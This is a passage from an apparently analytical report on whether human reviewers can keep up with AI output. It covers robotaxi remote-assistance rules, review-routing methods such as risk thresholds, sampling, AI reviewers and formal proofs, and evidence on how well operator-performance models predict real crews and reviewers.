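The rules also require companies to report when a vehicle is immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether several of their vehicles were immobilised at once. This should reveal some shared causes. But a vehicle counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. More than 96% of Waymo's stops in the blackout ended when the car drove on by itself, so they would not count, even if a car had blocked a junction for ten minutes while waiting for an answer. The state commission's separate definition, a stop of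 two minutes or more, does include them, but Waymo claims confidentiality for those reports.

Washington, DC may go further. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill of 9 November 2026 that would let a city agency set ratios of remote operators to vehicles and limit the operators' hours. The bill would also cap each company's fleet at 200 vehicles. A ratio based on an ordinary day could still leave operators overwhelmed in a power cut, as in the example with 40 cars per assistant, while one based on the worst day would require companies to pay many people to wait. The cap would do more to limit the damage when one event stops many cars, since no company could have more than 200 stuck at once, but it would also restrict the service on all other days.

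Two proposals in Congress address other parts of the problem. A transport bill that House leaders released in May 2026 would set licensing rules for the remote staff of driverless trucks and require those staff to be in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards to keep self-driving vehicles from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). To prevent a repeat of what happened during the San Francisco blackout, such standards would have to cover how a whole fleet behaves when many of its vehicles need help at once, which testing one vehicle with one assistant cannot show.

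## Choosing which outputs reach a person

An organisation that cannot find enough reviewers can send less output to the ones it has. Zoox, for example, plans to withdraw robotaxis when its assistants are too busy. Organisations that review documents, code or decisions have five main ways to do this, and each lets different faults through.

| Method | What enters | What a person still sees | What can slip through |
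|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Every output, with a risk score | Outputs that score above the threshold | Faults in outputs with low scores |
| Random sample | Every output | A fixed share, picked by chance | Nearly all faults outside the sample |
| AI reviewer | Every output | Outputs that the AI reviewer rejects or cannot decide | Faults that both AI systems miss |
| Machine check | Outputs that a program can test or prove | The requirement, and whatever the check leaves out | Outputs that meet a badly written requirement |
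| Limit on submissions | Only what the limit admits | Everything admitted | The usual misses; good work may also come late or never |

### A risk threshold in breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence for a threshold comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, and radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the scan without them.

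*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on the cancers that screening missed.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
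| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. Sensitivity is the detection rate, here the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had shown the same reduction in readings. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that they would not rise by more than 20%, and it showed this.

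Few studies of human review are this good, because random assignment rules out most other explanations and the follow-up revealed cancers that everyone had missed. The software studies described earlier had no comparable follow-up, so their stable revert rates are weak evidence about detection.

The trial supports a narrower conclusion than "AI can halve the need for review", because at least one radiologist read every scan and the threshold decided only whether a second would. Radiologists probably found the extra cancers because they saw the AI's marks and scores, since reading fewer scans twice would not by itself find more. The 44% reduction is in the number of readings. If each reading with AI took 10% longer, the saving in time would be 39%.

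The task was unusually stable too. The trial used one version of the AI system, one manufacturer's mammography machines and sixteen radiologists, eleven of whom read more than 5,000 scans a year. The screening programme determined how many women came, and cancers look much the same from year to year. A company that reviews a coding agent's work may get a new model every few months that makes new kinds of mistakes and writes more code.

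*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI system to 13,896 past scans, including 949 with cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The system gave scores of 1 to 7 to 68% of the scans, including 26 of the 949 with cancer. This suggests that if radiologists had read only the scans scoring 8 to 10, they would have read about two-thirds fewer scans and missed 2.7% of the cancers they caught. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the reduction in reading is approximate.

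A threshold chosen for one version of a system may not suit the next. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Someone has to check the threshold again after every update, even one that improves the system.

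### Moving the threshold with the backlog

The Swedish threshold stayed the same however busy the radiologists were. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Ziyao Wang and Svetlozar Rachev work out how a threshold should move if the aim is to minimise the combined cost of errors, reviews and delay. Their rule is to send an item to a person when

expected harm if the AI acts alone ≥ cost of the review + cost of the delay it adds

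The last term, the harm from making other items wait longer, grows with the queue. Suppose an error costs €100 and a review costs €3. When few items are waiting, one more adds perhaps €1 in delay costs, so people should review every item with at least a 4% chance of error. If the queue grows until one more item adds €5, the threshold rises to 8%, and an item with a 6% risk no longer gets a review. Wang and Rachev prove that in their model the best threshold never falls as the backlog grows. The reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model behaves in much the same way, but here the organisation sets the rule openly and can record which items went unreviewed.

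The AI system may also become less reliable, for instance because customers start sending a new kind of request. The risk scores then understate the risk. If errors become twice as likely at every score, an item with a score of 2% now has a 4% risk, so the score threshold for review should fall from 4% to 2%.

However, a less reliable system also sends more items to people, which makes delay more expensive. If the cost of added delay rises from €1 to €5 at the same time, the threshold stays at 4%, and if it rises further, the threshold should go up. To prove that the threshold falls, Wang and Rachev therefore assume that the added risk outweighs the added cost of delay at every score and every queue length. This assumption is demanding, because doubling the risk of a very safe item adds almost no risk.

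### When no threshold is enough

An organisation may also set a limit on risk that it will not exceed, however long the queue. Wang and Rachev show that this limit requires a minimum amount of human work, which no rule for choosing outputs can reduce. The minimum is the average rate at which items must go to people across the AI system's states, weighted by the time the system spends in each state. If this exceeds the reviewers' capacity, either the backlog grows without bound or the organisation breaks its risk limit.

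Suppose an AI system handles 200 items an hour, with risk scores spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and the company lets it act alone only when the risk is at most 8%. (Wang and Rachev instead limit the average harm from unreviewed items, but the reasoning is the same.) When the system is reliable, a fifth of the items exceed the limit, so 40 an hour go to people. If its errors become twice as likely, the actual risk of every item scored above 4% exceeds the limit, and 120 an hour go to people. The earlier team of six reviewers, at 6 minutes per item, can handle 60 an hour.

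| Share of time the AI is unreliable | Items an hour that people must review | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 80% |
| 20% | 56 | 93% |
| 25% | 60 | 100% |
| 30% | 64 | 107% |

At 30%, the company has to hire, accept more risk or give the AI fewer than about 187 items an hour, because the threshold is already as high as the safety limit allows.

Even a stable queue may be too slow. Suppose the system is unreliable 20% of the time and a bad spell lasts five hours. The backlog grows by 60 items an hour to 300, and the last item waits five hours for a review. After the bad spell ends, the team needs 15 hours to clear the backlog. If each action has to happen within ten minutes, the company would do better to pause the AI during bad spells.

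These results are theoretical, and the accompanying simulation adds little support. Wang and Rachev report that their moving threshold cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed one. But the fixed threshold sent people less than 3% of tasks. The human experts had an average of only 0.22 tasks at a time and each finished 1.2 a minute, so by Little's law they received about 0.26 of the 10 tasks that arrived each minute. With the costs stated in the paper, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would send people 42% of tasks and cost about 23 a minute, less than the 26 reported for the moving threshold. An optimal rule could not cost more than a fixed one, so the simulation probably contains an error.

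The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and this assumption matters. In *READY or Not* (2026), which examines when companies can rely on AI agents, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. In 311 of 496 policies, every case went to a person.

A simple example shows why the effect is so large. If an agent is right 70% of the time and the target is 78%, reviewers who are right 90% of the time have to take over 40% of all cases, chosen at random, while reviewers who are right 80% of the time have to take over 80% of them. If tired reviewers make more mistakes, a company that relies on them to reach such a target may send them even more work.

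### Assigning and ordering the items

Once a filter has picked the items, an organisation can still choose who reviews them. Suppose reviewer A has a 95% chance of judging one case correctly and a 90% chance with another, while reviewer B's chances are 90% and 60%. A is better at both, but each has time for only one. They can expect 1.55 correct decisions between them if A takes the case A is best at, and 1.80 if they swap.

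*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that does this for a whole batch of cases. It uses past decisions to estimate how likely each reviewer is to be right about each kind of case. It then looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps every reviewer within their workload limit. In tests on synthetic bank account applications, some of them fraudulent, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Compared with random assignment, the reduction ranged from 1% to 19% across six scenarios.

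The nine fraud analysts in these tests were simulated, so the gain with real analysts is unknown. Alves and colleagues point out that the best analysts may get the hardest cases and then look worse than the others. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare them fairly and see whether their accuracy has changed.

A common rule for ordering reviews is to start with the items for which delay does the most harm, allowing for how long each takes to review. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) adapts this rule for cases where an AI model labels the items and sometimes gets the labels wrong. Suppose the harm from a minute's delay is 10 for a threat, 5 for hate speech and 1 for an acceptable post. If only 30% of posts labelled "threat" are threats and the rest are acceptable, the average harm from a minute's delay is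 3.7. If 90% of posts labelled "hate speech" are hate speech and the rest are acceptable, the average is 4.6. A moderator should therefore start with the posts labelled "hate speech", although a rule that trusted the labels would put those labelled "threat" first.

Lee and colleagues prove that their corrected rule is close to the best possible when a reviewer is almost fully busy. In a simulation using real online comments, the rule also beat the best of 672 versions of a machine-learning alternative. But reordering a queue does not reduce the total work, so if utilisation is above 1, some items will still wait indefinitely, although they should be the ones whose delay does the least harm.

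### Random samples

A random sample is a poor way to stop faults. If people read 5% of outputs, they can catch at most about 5% of the faults. But the sample is useful because it includes outputs that a filter marked as safe, so it can reveal what the filter misses.

In the example with 200 items an hour, 160 fall below the threshold when the AI is reliable. Reviewers could read a random 5% of these, or 8 an hour, which would raise their utilisation from 67% to 80%. In a 40-hour week they would read 320 of the 6,400 low-risk items. If they found two faults, the best estimate would be 40 faults a week in the whole group, but the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 145. Even if they found none, there could be as many as 60. Several weeks of data would narrow these ranges, as long as the AI system and its work stayed the same.

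Measuring the detection rate takes much larger samples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defective items, so if the reviewer misses one, the measured rate falls from 100% to 50%. An evaluator can instead sample risky items more heavily, then weight the results to match the real mix. Seeded errors also help, because the organisation decides how many there are.

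Sampling suits errors that each do limited harm and that someone can correct later, such as wrong labels in a product catalogue. It is a bad substitute for human approval before an agent deletes a database.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer does not tire and can read everything, which no affordable human team could do. Anthropic's automatic check also caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the paid testers did. In medicine, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54% of cancers, including those that appeared later, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but it raised slightly more false alarms. In a simulation that replaced the second reader with the AI, reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers detected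 rose by 18%.

The same study shows why a good average result isn't enough. In a trial run at 12 sites, where the system didn't affect patients' care, the team found that the scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibration.

A more basic worry is that an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the system it checks. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 40 faults and an AI reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving 4. A second AI reviewer with the same detection rate would leave fewer than one on average if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but a copy of the first may leave all 4. Adding reviewers built on the same model can therefore look much safer than it is.

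Agreement between AI reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. Jarmak describes two graders that agree on 90 of 100 items. If each passes 90% of items, they would agree on 82 by chance. Two graders that pass everything would always agree but catch no faults. An AI reviewer needs to be tested on items with known faults, and retested when it or the system it reviews changes.

Naito objects that if one fallible system checks another, somebody has to verify the checker. If an AI does that too, it also needs a checker, and the chain ends with a person who has limited time. This objection is weaker than it seems, because people can find out how often the AI reviewer is wrong without repeating every check. They can examine a random sample of its approvals and plant known faults, as they would to assess a human reviewer.

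Naito's objection is stronger where the law makes a named person responsible for each decision, because that person cannot rely on an average. It is also stronger where outsiders submit the work, because someone who wants a bad paper or patent application accepted can use AI to rewrite it until an AI reviewer passes it. Trying a thousand versions on a human examiner would be much harder.

### Outputs that a machine can check

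An ordinary program can check whether some outputs are correct, so a person does not have to. For example, a test can run code and compare the result with the right answer. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts by AI agents at 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every attempt, but only 44% of its submissions solved the task according to an independent check. A team that read everything this model submitted would have spent more than half of its reviews on work that a program could have rejected.

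Passing the tests shows only that the code works in the cases they cover, and Dissanayake's participants missed most of the faults that their tests did not reveal. A formal proof can go further because it covers every possible input. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes each definition, statement and step in a precise language, and a small trusted program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. A mathematician who trusts that program does not have to read the steps to know that the theorem is true.

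The mathematician still has to read the theorem. Suppose an AI system proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this, since an empty list is never out of order. The theorem should also have required the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Mistakes like this are easy to make when definitions are long, and the proof assistant cannot find them because it has no information about what the author meant.

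Reviewers must also confirm that the proof does not rest on an extra assumption or an unfinished step, and that the program checked the final version. Most of this is quick, and software can do part of it. If refereeing a proof takes 20 hours and checking its statement and definitions takes 2, the same people can review ten times as many results. Reviewers still have to judge whether each result is new and worth publishing, so a journal could receive more correct but trivial theorems than it can handle.

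The method works only where someone can state precisely what "correct" means. Nobody can do that for a fair refund decision or a sound medical plan. But many outputs combine parts that a program can check with parts that people must judge. In a financial report, a program can check the arithmetic and whether the references exist, which leaves people more time to review the argument.

### Limits on submissions

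The methods so far reduce how much people read without limiting what is submitted. Naito argues for also limiting submissions at institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit, errors can do serious harm, no program can establish correctness, and people are accountable for the decision. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI. In 2026 arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two submissions a month.

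His main argument is that extra capacity only postpones overload while growth continues. At the 30% annual growth in the earlier example, a team with twice the capacity it needs falls behind in 2.6 years. If a limit cuts growth to 15%, the same team lasts almost five years, and if the limit stops growth, the team never falls behind. But a limit per person stops growth only if the number of submitters is steady and they cannot open extra accounts, so the institution has to verify identities.

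People may also respond by putting more into each submission. Naito therefore proposes a score based on things a computer can count, such as the claims, pages and references in a patent application. Each count is divided by the typical number, results below 1 are raised to 1, and the results are multiplied. An otherwise typical application with twice the usual claims and pages scores 4. Submitters whose score is too high would have to spend time waiting, with proof of identity, before their application joined the queue. Naito offers this only to show that a limit can work without anyone judging content, and hopes for something less burdensome. A separate cap on reviewers' hours would protect them even if the score were wrong.

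One objection Naito answers is that better AI will make fewer mistakes. He replies that if applications triple while the error rate halves, harmful approvals still rise by half. He gives a similar answer to people who would accept superficial review as long as AI errs less often than humans, because he says the number of serious failures is what matters in these fields. His argument is right about the harm but leaves out the benefit. If useful approvals also triple, society may be better off, and a limit would block good applications along with bad ones.

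Another objection is that institutions could hire more reviewers. Naito replies that hiring adds a roughly steady number each year, while submissions can grow by a percentage. This reasonably describes a journal that depends on volunteers. But a patent office that charges enough to pay for each examination could hire in proportion to its applications, at least until it ran out of qualified people. Naito doubts that fees would limit volume fairly, because rich applicants can pay for any number of applications while others cannot.

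Requiring people to disclose their use of AI would not help much, as curl's maintainers found. Naito notes that widely used detectors wrongly labeled more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. He argues that a right to submit does not entitle anyone to an immediate decision, and that applicants could keep their original filing date while they wait. He concedes that delay is harder to defend in court cases, where it can itself be an injustice. He also concedes that wealthy applicants could pay others to wait for them, and that waiting is hardest for people who are disabled or poor, or who live far away.

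Naito simulated the scheme under 100,000 combinations of assumptions to estimate how much time it would gain. In 91% of them, a limit on submissions together with the score kept the load within capacity for longer than extra reviewers alone, with a median gain of three years. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the scheme did better than extra reviewers alone in fewer than half. A limit by itself never did worse, as long as running it took no money from review, and it helped most where submissions grew fastest. Nobody has tried the full scheme, so these figures depend on the ranges Naito chose. Even with both measures, half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median case, and the institution would still have to decide whose work has to wait.

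## How well earlier operator models predicted performance

Few of the models described so far have a record of predicting how people review AI output. Researchers in other fields have tested similar models against real operators, and their results suggest how far to trust predictions about reviewers.

A model can match what people do in three ways, each harder than the last. Suppose a company models its refund reviews using the log for March. It can fit known data by adjusting the model until it reproduces the waiting times in March. It can predict new data from the same setting, such as the waiting times in April with the same reviewers, software and AI agent. Or it can predict a changed setting, such as what will happen after it installs a different agent. A company deciding on a deployment needs the third, because it has no log of the new arrangement. Project Ernestine succeeded at this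 for average call times on a new workstation.

### Crews in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear regulators want to know how likely a control room crew is to fail at a vital action during an accident. Real accidents are too rare to measure this directly, so analysts estimate it with human reliability analysis. They study the task, the displays, the procedures and the time available, and turn their findings into a probability of failure. In some methods, analysts start from a standard probability and multiply it to account for factors such as stress or poor training. In others, they describe how a crew might go wrong and then judge how likely that is.

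Earlier tests had mostly compared these methods with each other, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*. Methods can agree and all be wrong, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and partners in nine other countries compared the methods' predictions with the performance of real crews. In the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 licensed crews worked through two kinds of accident in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. One was a broken tube in a steam generator and the other was a loss of the steam generators' water supply, each in a simple and a complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible failures. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors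 reviewed the predictions before seeing the results.

| Action | Failed, simple version | Failed, complex version | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the broken generator in time | 1 of 14 crews | 7 of 14 | A second leak, and no radiation readings |
| Start emergency cooling before the generators ran dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Two of three water gauges gave false readings |

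In the hardest task, crews had five minutes to notice that a valve they had just closed was still leaking, and all seven crews given the task failed.

As a group, the analysts gave the harder actions higher probabilities of failure, but many individual analyses put the actions in the wrong order. Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each action, the analysts' estimates differed by a factor of about 10 for the loss of water and up to 100 for the broken tube. With a tenfold difference, one analyst could predict that reviewers will miss 3 faults in 100 and another that they will miss 30.

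Many analysts were too optimistic about the hardest actions. One team put the probability of missing the leaking valve at 2.5%. If that were right and the crews failed independently, the chance of all seven crews missing it would have been about 6 in a trillion. The team had assumed that a crew had nothing left to diagnose once it had started the right emergency procedure. Its method was meant to be conservative, but the NRC reports that no method was consistently so, and warns against treating any method's estimates as a safe upper bound.

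Analysts could also be too pessimistic. All seven crews that started emergency cooling too late to stop the generators running dry still started it in time to protect the reactor core. Most analysts had assumed that a crew that failed once would probably fail again. But by then the false gauges showed flat lines, which were much easier to recognise as a malfunction, and the analysts gave this new information too little weight.

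The evidence is much weaker for easy actions. When none of 14 crews fails, the true probability of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 13%, so predictions that differ a thousandfold can all fit the result. Failure counts also don't show how crews succeeded. Of the three crews that started cooling in time despite the false gauges, only one had spotted the faulty readings. The other two started it because their own earlier actions had raised the reactor's pressure, which happened to meet another criterion for starting. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a faulty pull request because of its formatting would count as having caught the fault.

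### Different analysts, same method

Nearly every method in the Halden study had only one team, so a bad prediction could have come from the method or the team. A second study, at an American plant's training simulator, separated the two. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report that nine teams took part, and that eight of them were each paired with another team using the same method. For most actions, estimates made with the same method differed by a factor of 10 or less. That is still a large difference, and much of it came from choices the methods left to the teams, such as which steps to time and whether to assume that a crew would correct its own mistakes.

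Most of the teams ranked the actions correctly, except that some reversed the two hardest. Many again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action, at which all four crews failed. Liao and colleagues suggest that predictions were somewhat more consistent than at Halden partly because some analysts had learned from the first study, and partly because analysts could visit the plant and interview its staff. But analysts who relied too heavily on the opinions of trainers or operators sometimes made worse predictions. Talking through the scenario step by step with plant staff seemed to work better than asking them whether a crew would take a given action.

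*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), the final report, notes significant agreement between the two studies about the methods' strengths and weaknesses. Both studies tested predictions about a changed setting, since the analysts had no data on these crews in these accidents. The analysts often foresaw what would give crews trouble and had some success in ranking the actions, but their probabilities were unreliable, especially for the actions most likely to go wrong. A prediction that reviewers will miss more faults in long pull requests than in short ones therefore deserves more trust than a prediction that they will catch 85% of faults.

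NRC recommends that analysts work out in detail how a crew could fail, including the judgements it must make while following a procedure, and then check that they have given harder actions higher failure probabilities. Several teams seem to have skipped this simple check. NRC also recommends clearer scales for rating factors such as stress, and a hybrid method that combines the strengths of existing methods. The methods with the most detailed descriptions often predicted what crews would do, but their probabilities were not necessarily closer to the results.

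### Operators of simulated vehicles

Crandall and Cummings built the model in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2008) from logs of people doing the task, whereas human reliability analysts mostly apply general rules to a new task. Each operator had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze using two, four, six or eight simulated vehicles, and to get every vehicle out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on video.

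The model uses data from the logs on what a vehicle does while the operator attends to it, what it does when left alone, how long the operator takes to turn to another vehicle, and which one they choose. A simulated mission repeats this cycle until the time is up, drawing each step from moments in the logs when the vehicles were in a similar state.

Sixty-four people took part, in four groups of 16. The first group had basic software. The second had software that suggested two possible cities, one of which was correct 70 to 75% of the time. The third had vehicles that chose their own destination after 15 seconds without instructions, and the fourth had both improvements. Crandall and Cummings built the model from the first group's logs alone. It reproduced that group's results closely, but it had been fitted to that group's data. They then edited the model to represent the improvements and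 used it to predict the other groups' results. Of the 24 predictions, which covered objects collected and vehicles lost for each group and number of vehicles, 22 fell within the 95% confidence interval around the observed average.

The model successfully predicted performance in a changed setting, but this was easier than the count suggests. The modellers used another experiment's data on how long people took to find a city with the suggestions, so the model did not have to predict how much the suggestions would help. They also scaled each prediction to correct for the model's errors with the first group. The effects of the improvements were also hard to distinguish from chance. Only the group with both improvements collected significantly more objects than the group with neither, and the number of vehicles lost did not differ significantly. A prediction of no change might have passed many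 of the same tests.

For the group with both improvements, the model's predictions were too optimistic at every team size, with too many objects and too few lost vehicles. Only one of these eight predictions fell outside its confidence interval, but a planner who relied on them would have had less margin for error than expected.

The model did worse in a later experiment in which 12 people each supervised eight vehicles. Crandall and Cummings had used it to search for the best order for attending to the vehicles, and in one version of the task the software followed that order in choosing the next vehicle. The model predicted significantly more collected objects than people achieved, and more than twice as many lost vehicles. Each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than in the original logs, apparently because people needed time to understand the situation of a vehicle they had not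 picked themselves. The model's predictions agreed with the results once the modellers put in the longer times, but they had measured those times in the new experiment, so they were again fitting the model to existing data. Participants scored no better with the recommended order than when they chose for themselves.

A company could have the same problem if it lets software assign reviews that people used to choose themselves, because the review times in its old logs would be too short. Crandall and Cummings had to correct the model even for a more sensitive mouse wheel, which let people search the map much faster.

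Another of their experiments, also with 12 people, tested the fan-out formulas. Performance was best with four to six vehicles. The simple formula gave an estimate in that range when they measured neglect and interaction times with six or eight vehicles, but its estimate was too low when they measured with two or four. People with few vehicles had spare time and kept correcting the vehicles, which shortened the neglect time. Cummings and Mitchell's version, which adds waiting time, gave more consistent estimates, but they were too low.

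A simulation built from the logs for one team size predicted the general trend for the others. It became less accurate the further it extrapolated, particularly when built from the two-vehicle logs.

### A Navy team and its simulated counterpart

*Computational GOMS Modeling of a Complex Team Task* (Kieras and Santoro, 2004) is the best-documented attempt at task analysis of a whole team. The US Navy hoped that new workstations would let fewer people run the room from which a warship's sensors and weapons are controlled. Operators there watch aircraft and ships on a radar-like display, report new ones by radio, and question or warn any that come too close. Kieras and Santoro wrote a separate GOMS model for each of four operators and had the models exchange messages over a simulated intercom. The scenario covered about an hour and a half and included 70 aircraft and ships and some 650 events.

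The Navy had tested a prototype of the workstation with real teams, so the modellers could compare their predictions with the teams' performance. Several kinds of action happened within about 10% of the predicted time. But the predictions for reporting new aircraft or ships and for questioning them were wrong by 33 to 46%, because the simulated team acted much earlier than the real ones. The model followed rules that Navy experts had supplied for when to act, and the real teams apparently did not. Kieras and Santoro could not tell whether the experts, the teams or the experiment was at fault. They had built the model from the experts' rules instead of fitting it to the teams' results, so the comparison tested whether it could predict performance in a changed setting, which it did for some actions but not for others.

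Testing the model properly would have required more teams, several scenarios and tighter control over how each team worked. Kieras and Santoro concluded that nobody would ever pay for this. They suggested instead that experts watch the model perform and correct whatever looks wrong. This would catch mistakes in how the modellers wrote down the rules, but it would probably not have exposed the largest errors here, because the model was already doing what the experts recommended.

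They also argue that in such complex tasks a model can produce clearer results than a test with users. Their simulated teams missed many events when members worked separately, and did better when members announced events to each other. The results are clear because every simulated operator follows the specified procedure, whereas real Navy teams, like many review teams, organise themselves as they like.

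The models took less effort to build than people often assume. Santoro built all of them, despite having never done cognitive modelling before. The slow part was programming a simulated workstation for the models to use, including navigation calculations that the two researchers could not find documented anywhere. They also had to extend GOMS to allow interruptions, because an aircraft could vanish from the display while a simulated operator was still working on it. A model of reviewers who are often interrupted would need the same extension.

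### Moving urgent scans forward

Hospitals use AI triage software to search medical images for signs of urgent conditions and move suspicious scans up a radiologist's queue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 such devices. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), a paper by FDA researchers, uses queueing theory to calculate the average wait before and after a hospital installs one. It finds that the software shortens the wait more when radiologists are busy and short-staffed.

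A standard formula for queues with two levels of priority explains why. Suppose one radiologist always takes flagged scans first, but finishes the current scan before starting another. Let S be the average reading time, ρ the utilisation and ρ_f the part of it that comes from flagged scans. If reading times are exponential,

wait for flagged scans = ρ × S ÷ (1 − ρ_f)

wait for other scans = wait for flagged scans ÷ (1 − ρ)

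The table assumes that a reading takes 10 minutes on average, that 10% of patients have the urgent condition, and that the software flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else.

| Average wait | At 40% utilisation | At 80% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan, without the software | 6.7 min | 40 min |
| Flagged scans | 4.3 min | 9.3 min |
| Other scans | 7.2 min | 46.7 min |
| All patients with the condition | 4.6 min | 13.1 min |

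Patients with the condition wait about 2 minutes less on average in the quiet department and 27 minutes less in the busy one. The average wait across all patients does not change, because the software only reorders the work. Patients whose urgent condition the software misses have the most to lose, since in the busy department they wait almost 7 minutes longer than before.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the calculation to hospitals with several devices, where more groups of patients compete for priority, and estimates how much time each group gains or loses. It compares the theory with a simulation, including for a hypothetical department with nine conditions and four devices. The 2023 paper reports that its results agree with simulations.

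Agreement between the formula and the simulation is good evidence that the mathematics is correct for a hospital that works as assumed. It does not show that the model fits even existing data, because neither is a record of how long patients waited. To test the prediction, researchers would compare it with the times at which radiologists opened real scans before and after the software arrived.

Those records could show changes in behaviour that the example above leaves out. Radiologists might not always open flagged scans first, and they might spend longer on a scan because the software had flagged it, much as the vehicle operators needed longer when the software chose for them. If flagged scans took 12 minutes instead of 10, the average wait for the other scans in the busy department would rise from 47 minutes to 61.

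## What a capacity estimate must show before a deployment relies on it

No one can test a promise that people will review an AI system's output if it doesn't specify how much they will review, how carefully and how soon. A company can instead make a claim with numbers. For the team of six in the earlier examples, the claim might be that at peak load they can review 50 items an hour, catch at least 90% of the faulty ones, and decide on at least 95% of all items within 30 minutes of arrival.

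The three numbers must all hold at the same time, since the team could meet any deadline by skimming. With 6-minute reviews, Erlang C predicts that the team would decide 97% of items within 30 minutes, which would meet the deadline. But the formula cannot predict whether the team would catch 90% of the faults.

The estimate also needs to define "peak load", which could be the busiest hours of a normal week plus any growth the company expects before it next checks the estimate. If 50 an hour is only the average and the busiest hours bring 60, the team will be at its limit during those hours, when the capacity claim matters most.

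### Measured inputs and unseen weeks

A capacity estimate needs the arrival rate for each hour of the week, the active review time, the amount of rework, and the time reviewers have left after meetings and breaks. These figures should come from the company's own reviewers and the AI system it plans to use. Before deployment, the company can run the system on past cases and time people as they review the results.

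A capacity estimate needs more than a small sample of review times. Suppose 100 timed reviews average 6 minutes and the times are roughly exponentially distributed. The true average could plausibly be from 4.8 to 7.2 minutes. At 4.8 minutes, items would wait less than a minute on average, but at 7.2 the queue would keep growing. A full week of 2,000 reviews would narrow the range to 5.7 to 6.3 minutes.

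The company also has to know how careful the timed reviews were. If reviewers caught only 40% of faults in those reviews, the company can't use their 6-minute average to estimate how long it takes to catch 90%.

The next step is to validate the model by testing its predictions against data that nobody used to build it. The company could build the model from eight weeks of logs, record its predictions for the next eight, and compare them with what happened. The predictions should include the wait in the busiest hours and the share of late decisions, because an overall average can look right when errors cancel out, as they did in Project Ernestine.

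Even if the six reviewers' queue behaved exactly as Erlang C assumes, its average wait would vary from one 40-hour week to the next, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 minutes around an average of 3.5. A single week averaging 5 minutes would therefore be only weak evidence that the model is wrong. Over eight weeks, chance would move the average by only about a minute either way.

The model should also be more accurate than a forecast that the next eight weeks will look like the last eight. If it isn't, the company has no evidence yet that the model can predict anything new. Even a model that passes has been tested only under familiar conditions, with the same people and a similar load.

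### A trial at peak load

A trial at peak load tests whether reviewers keep their speed and accuracy when they are busy, which Erlang C assumes. A team that normally receives 40 items an hour could set aside some non-urgent items and add them later, so that 50 an hour arrive for a whole shift. The trial should run for several days, and the company should record overtime, because reviewers can rush or work late for one afternoon without showing what they can sustain.

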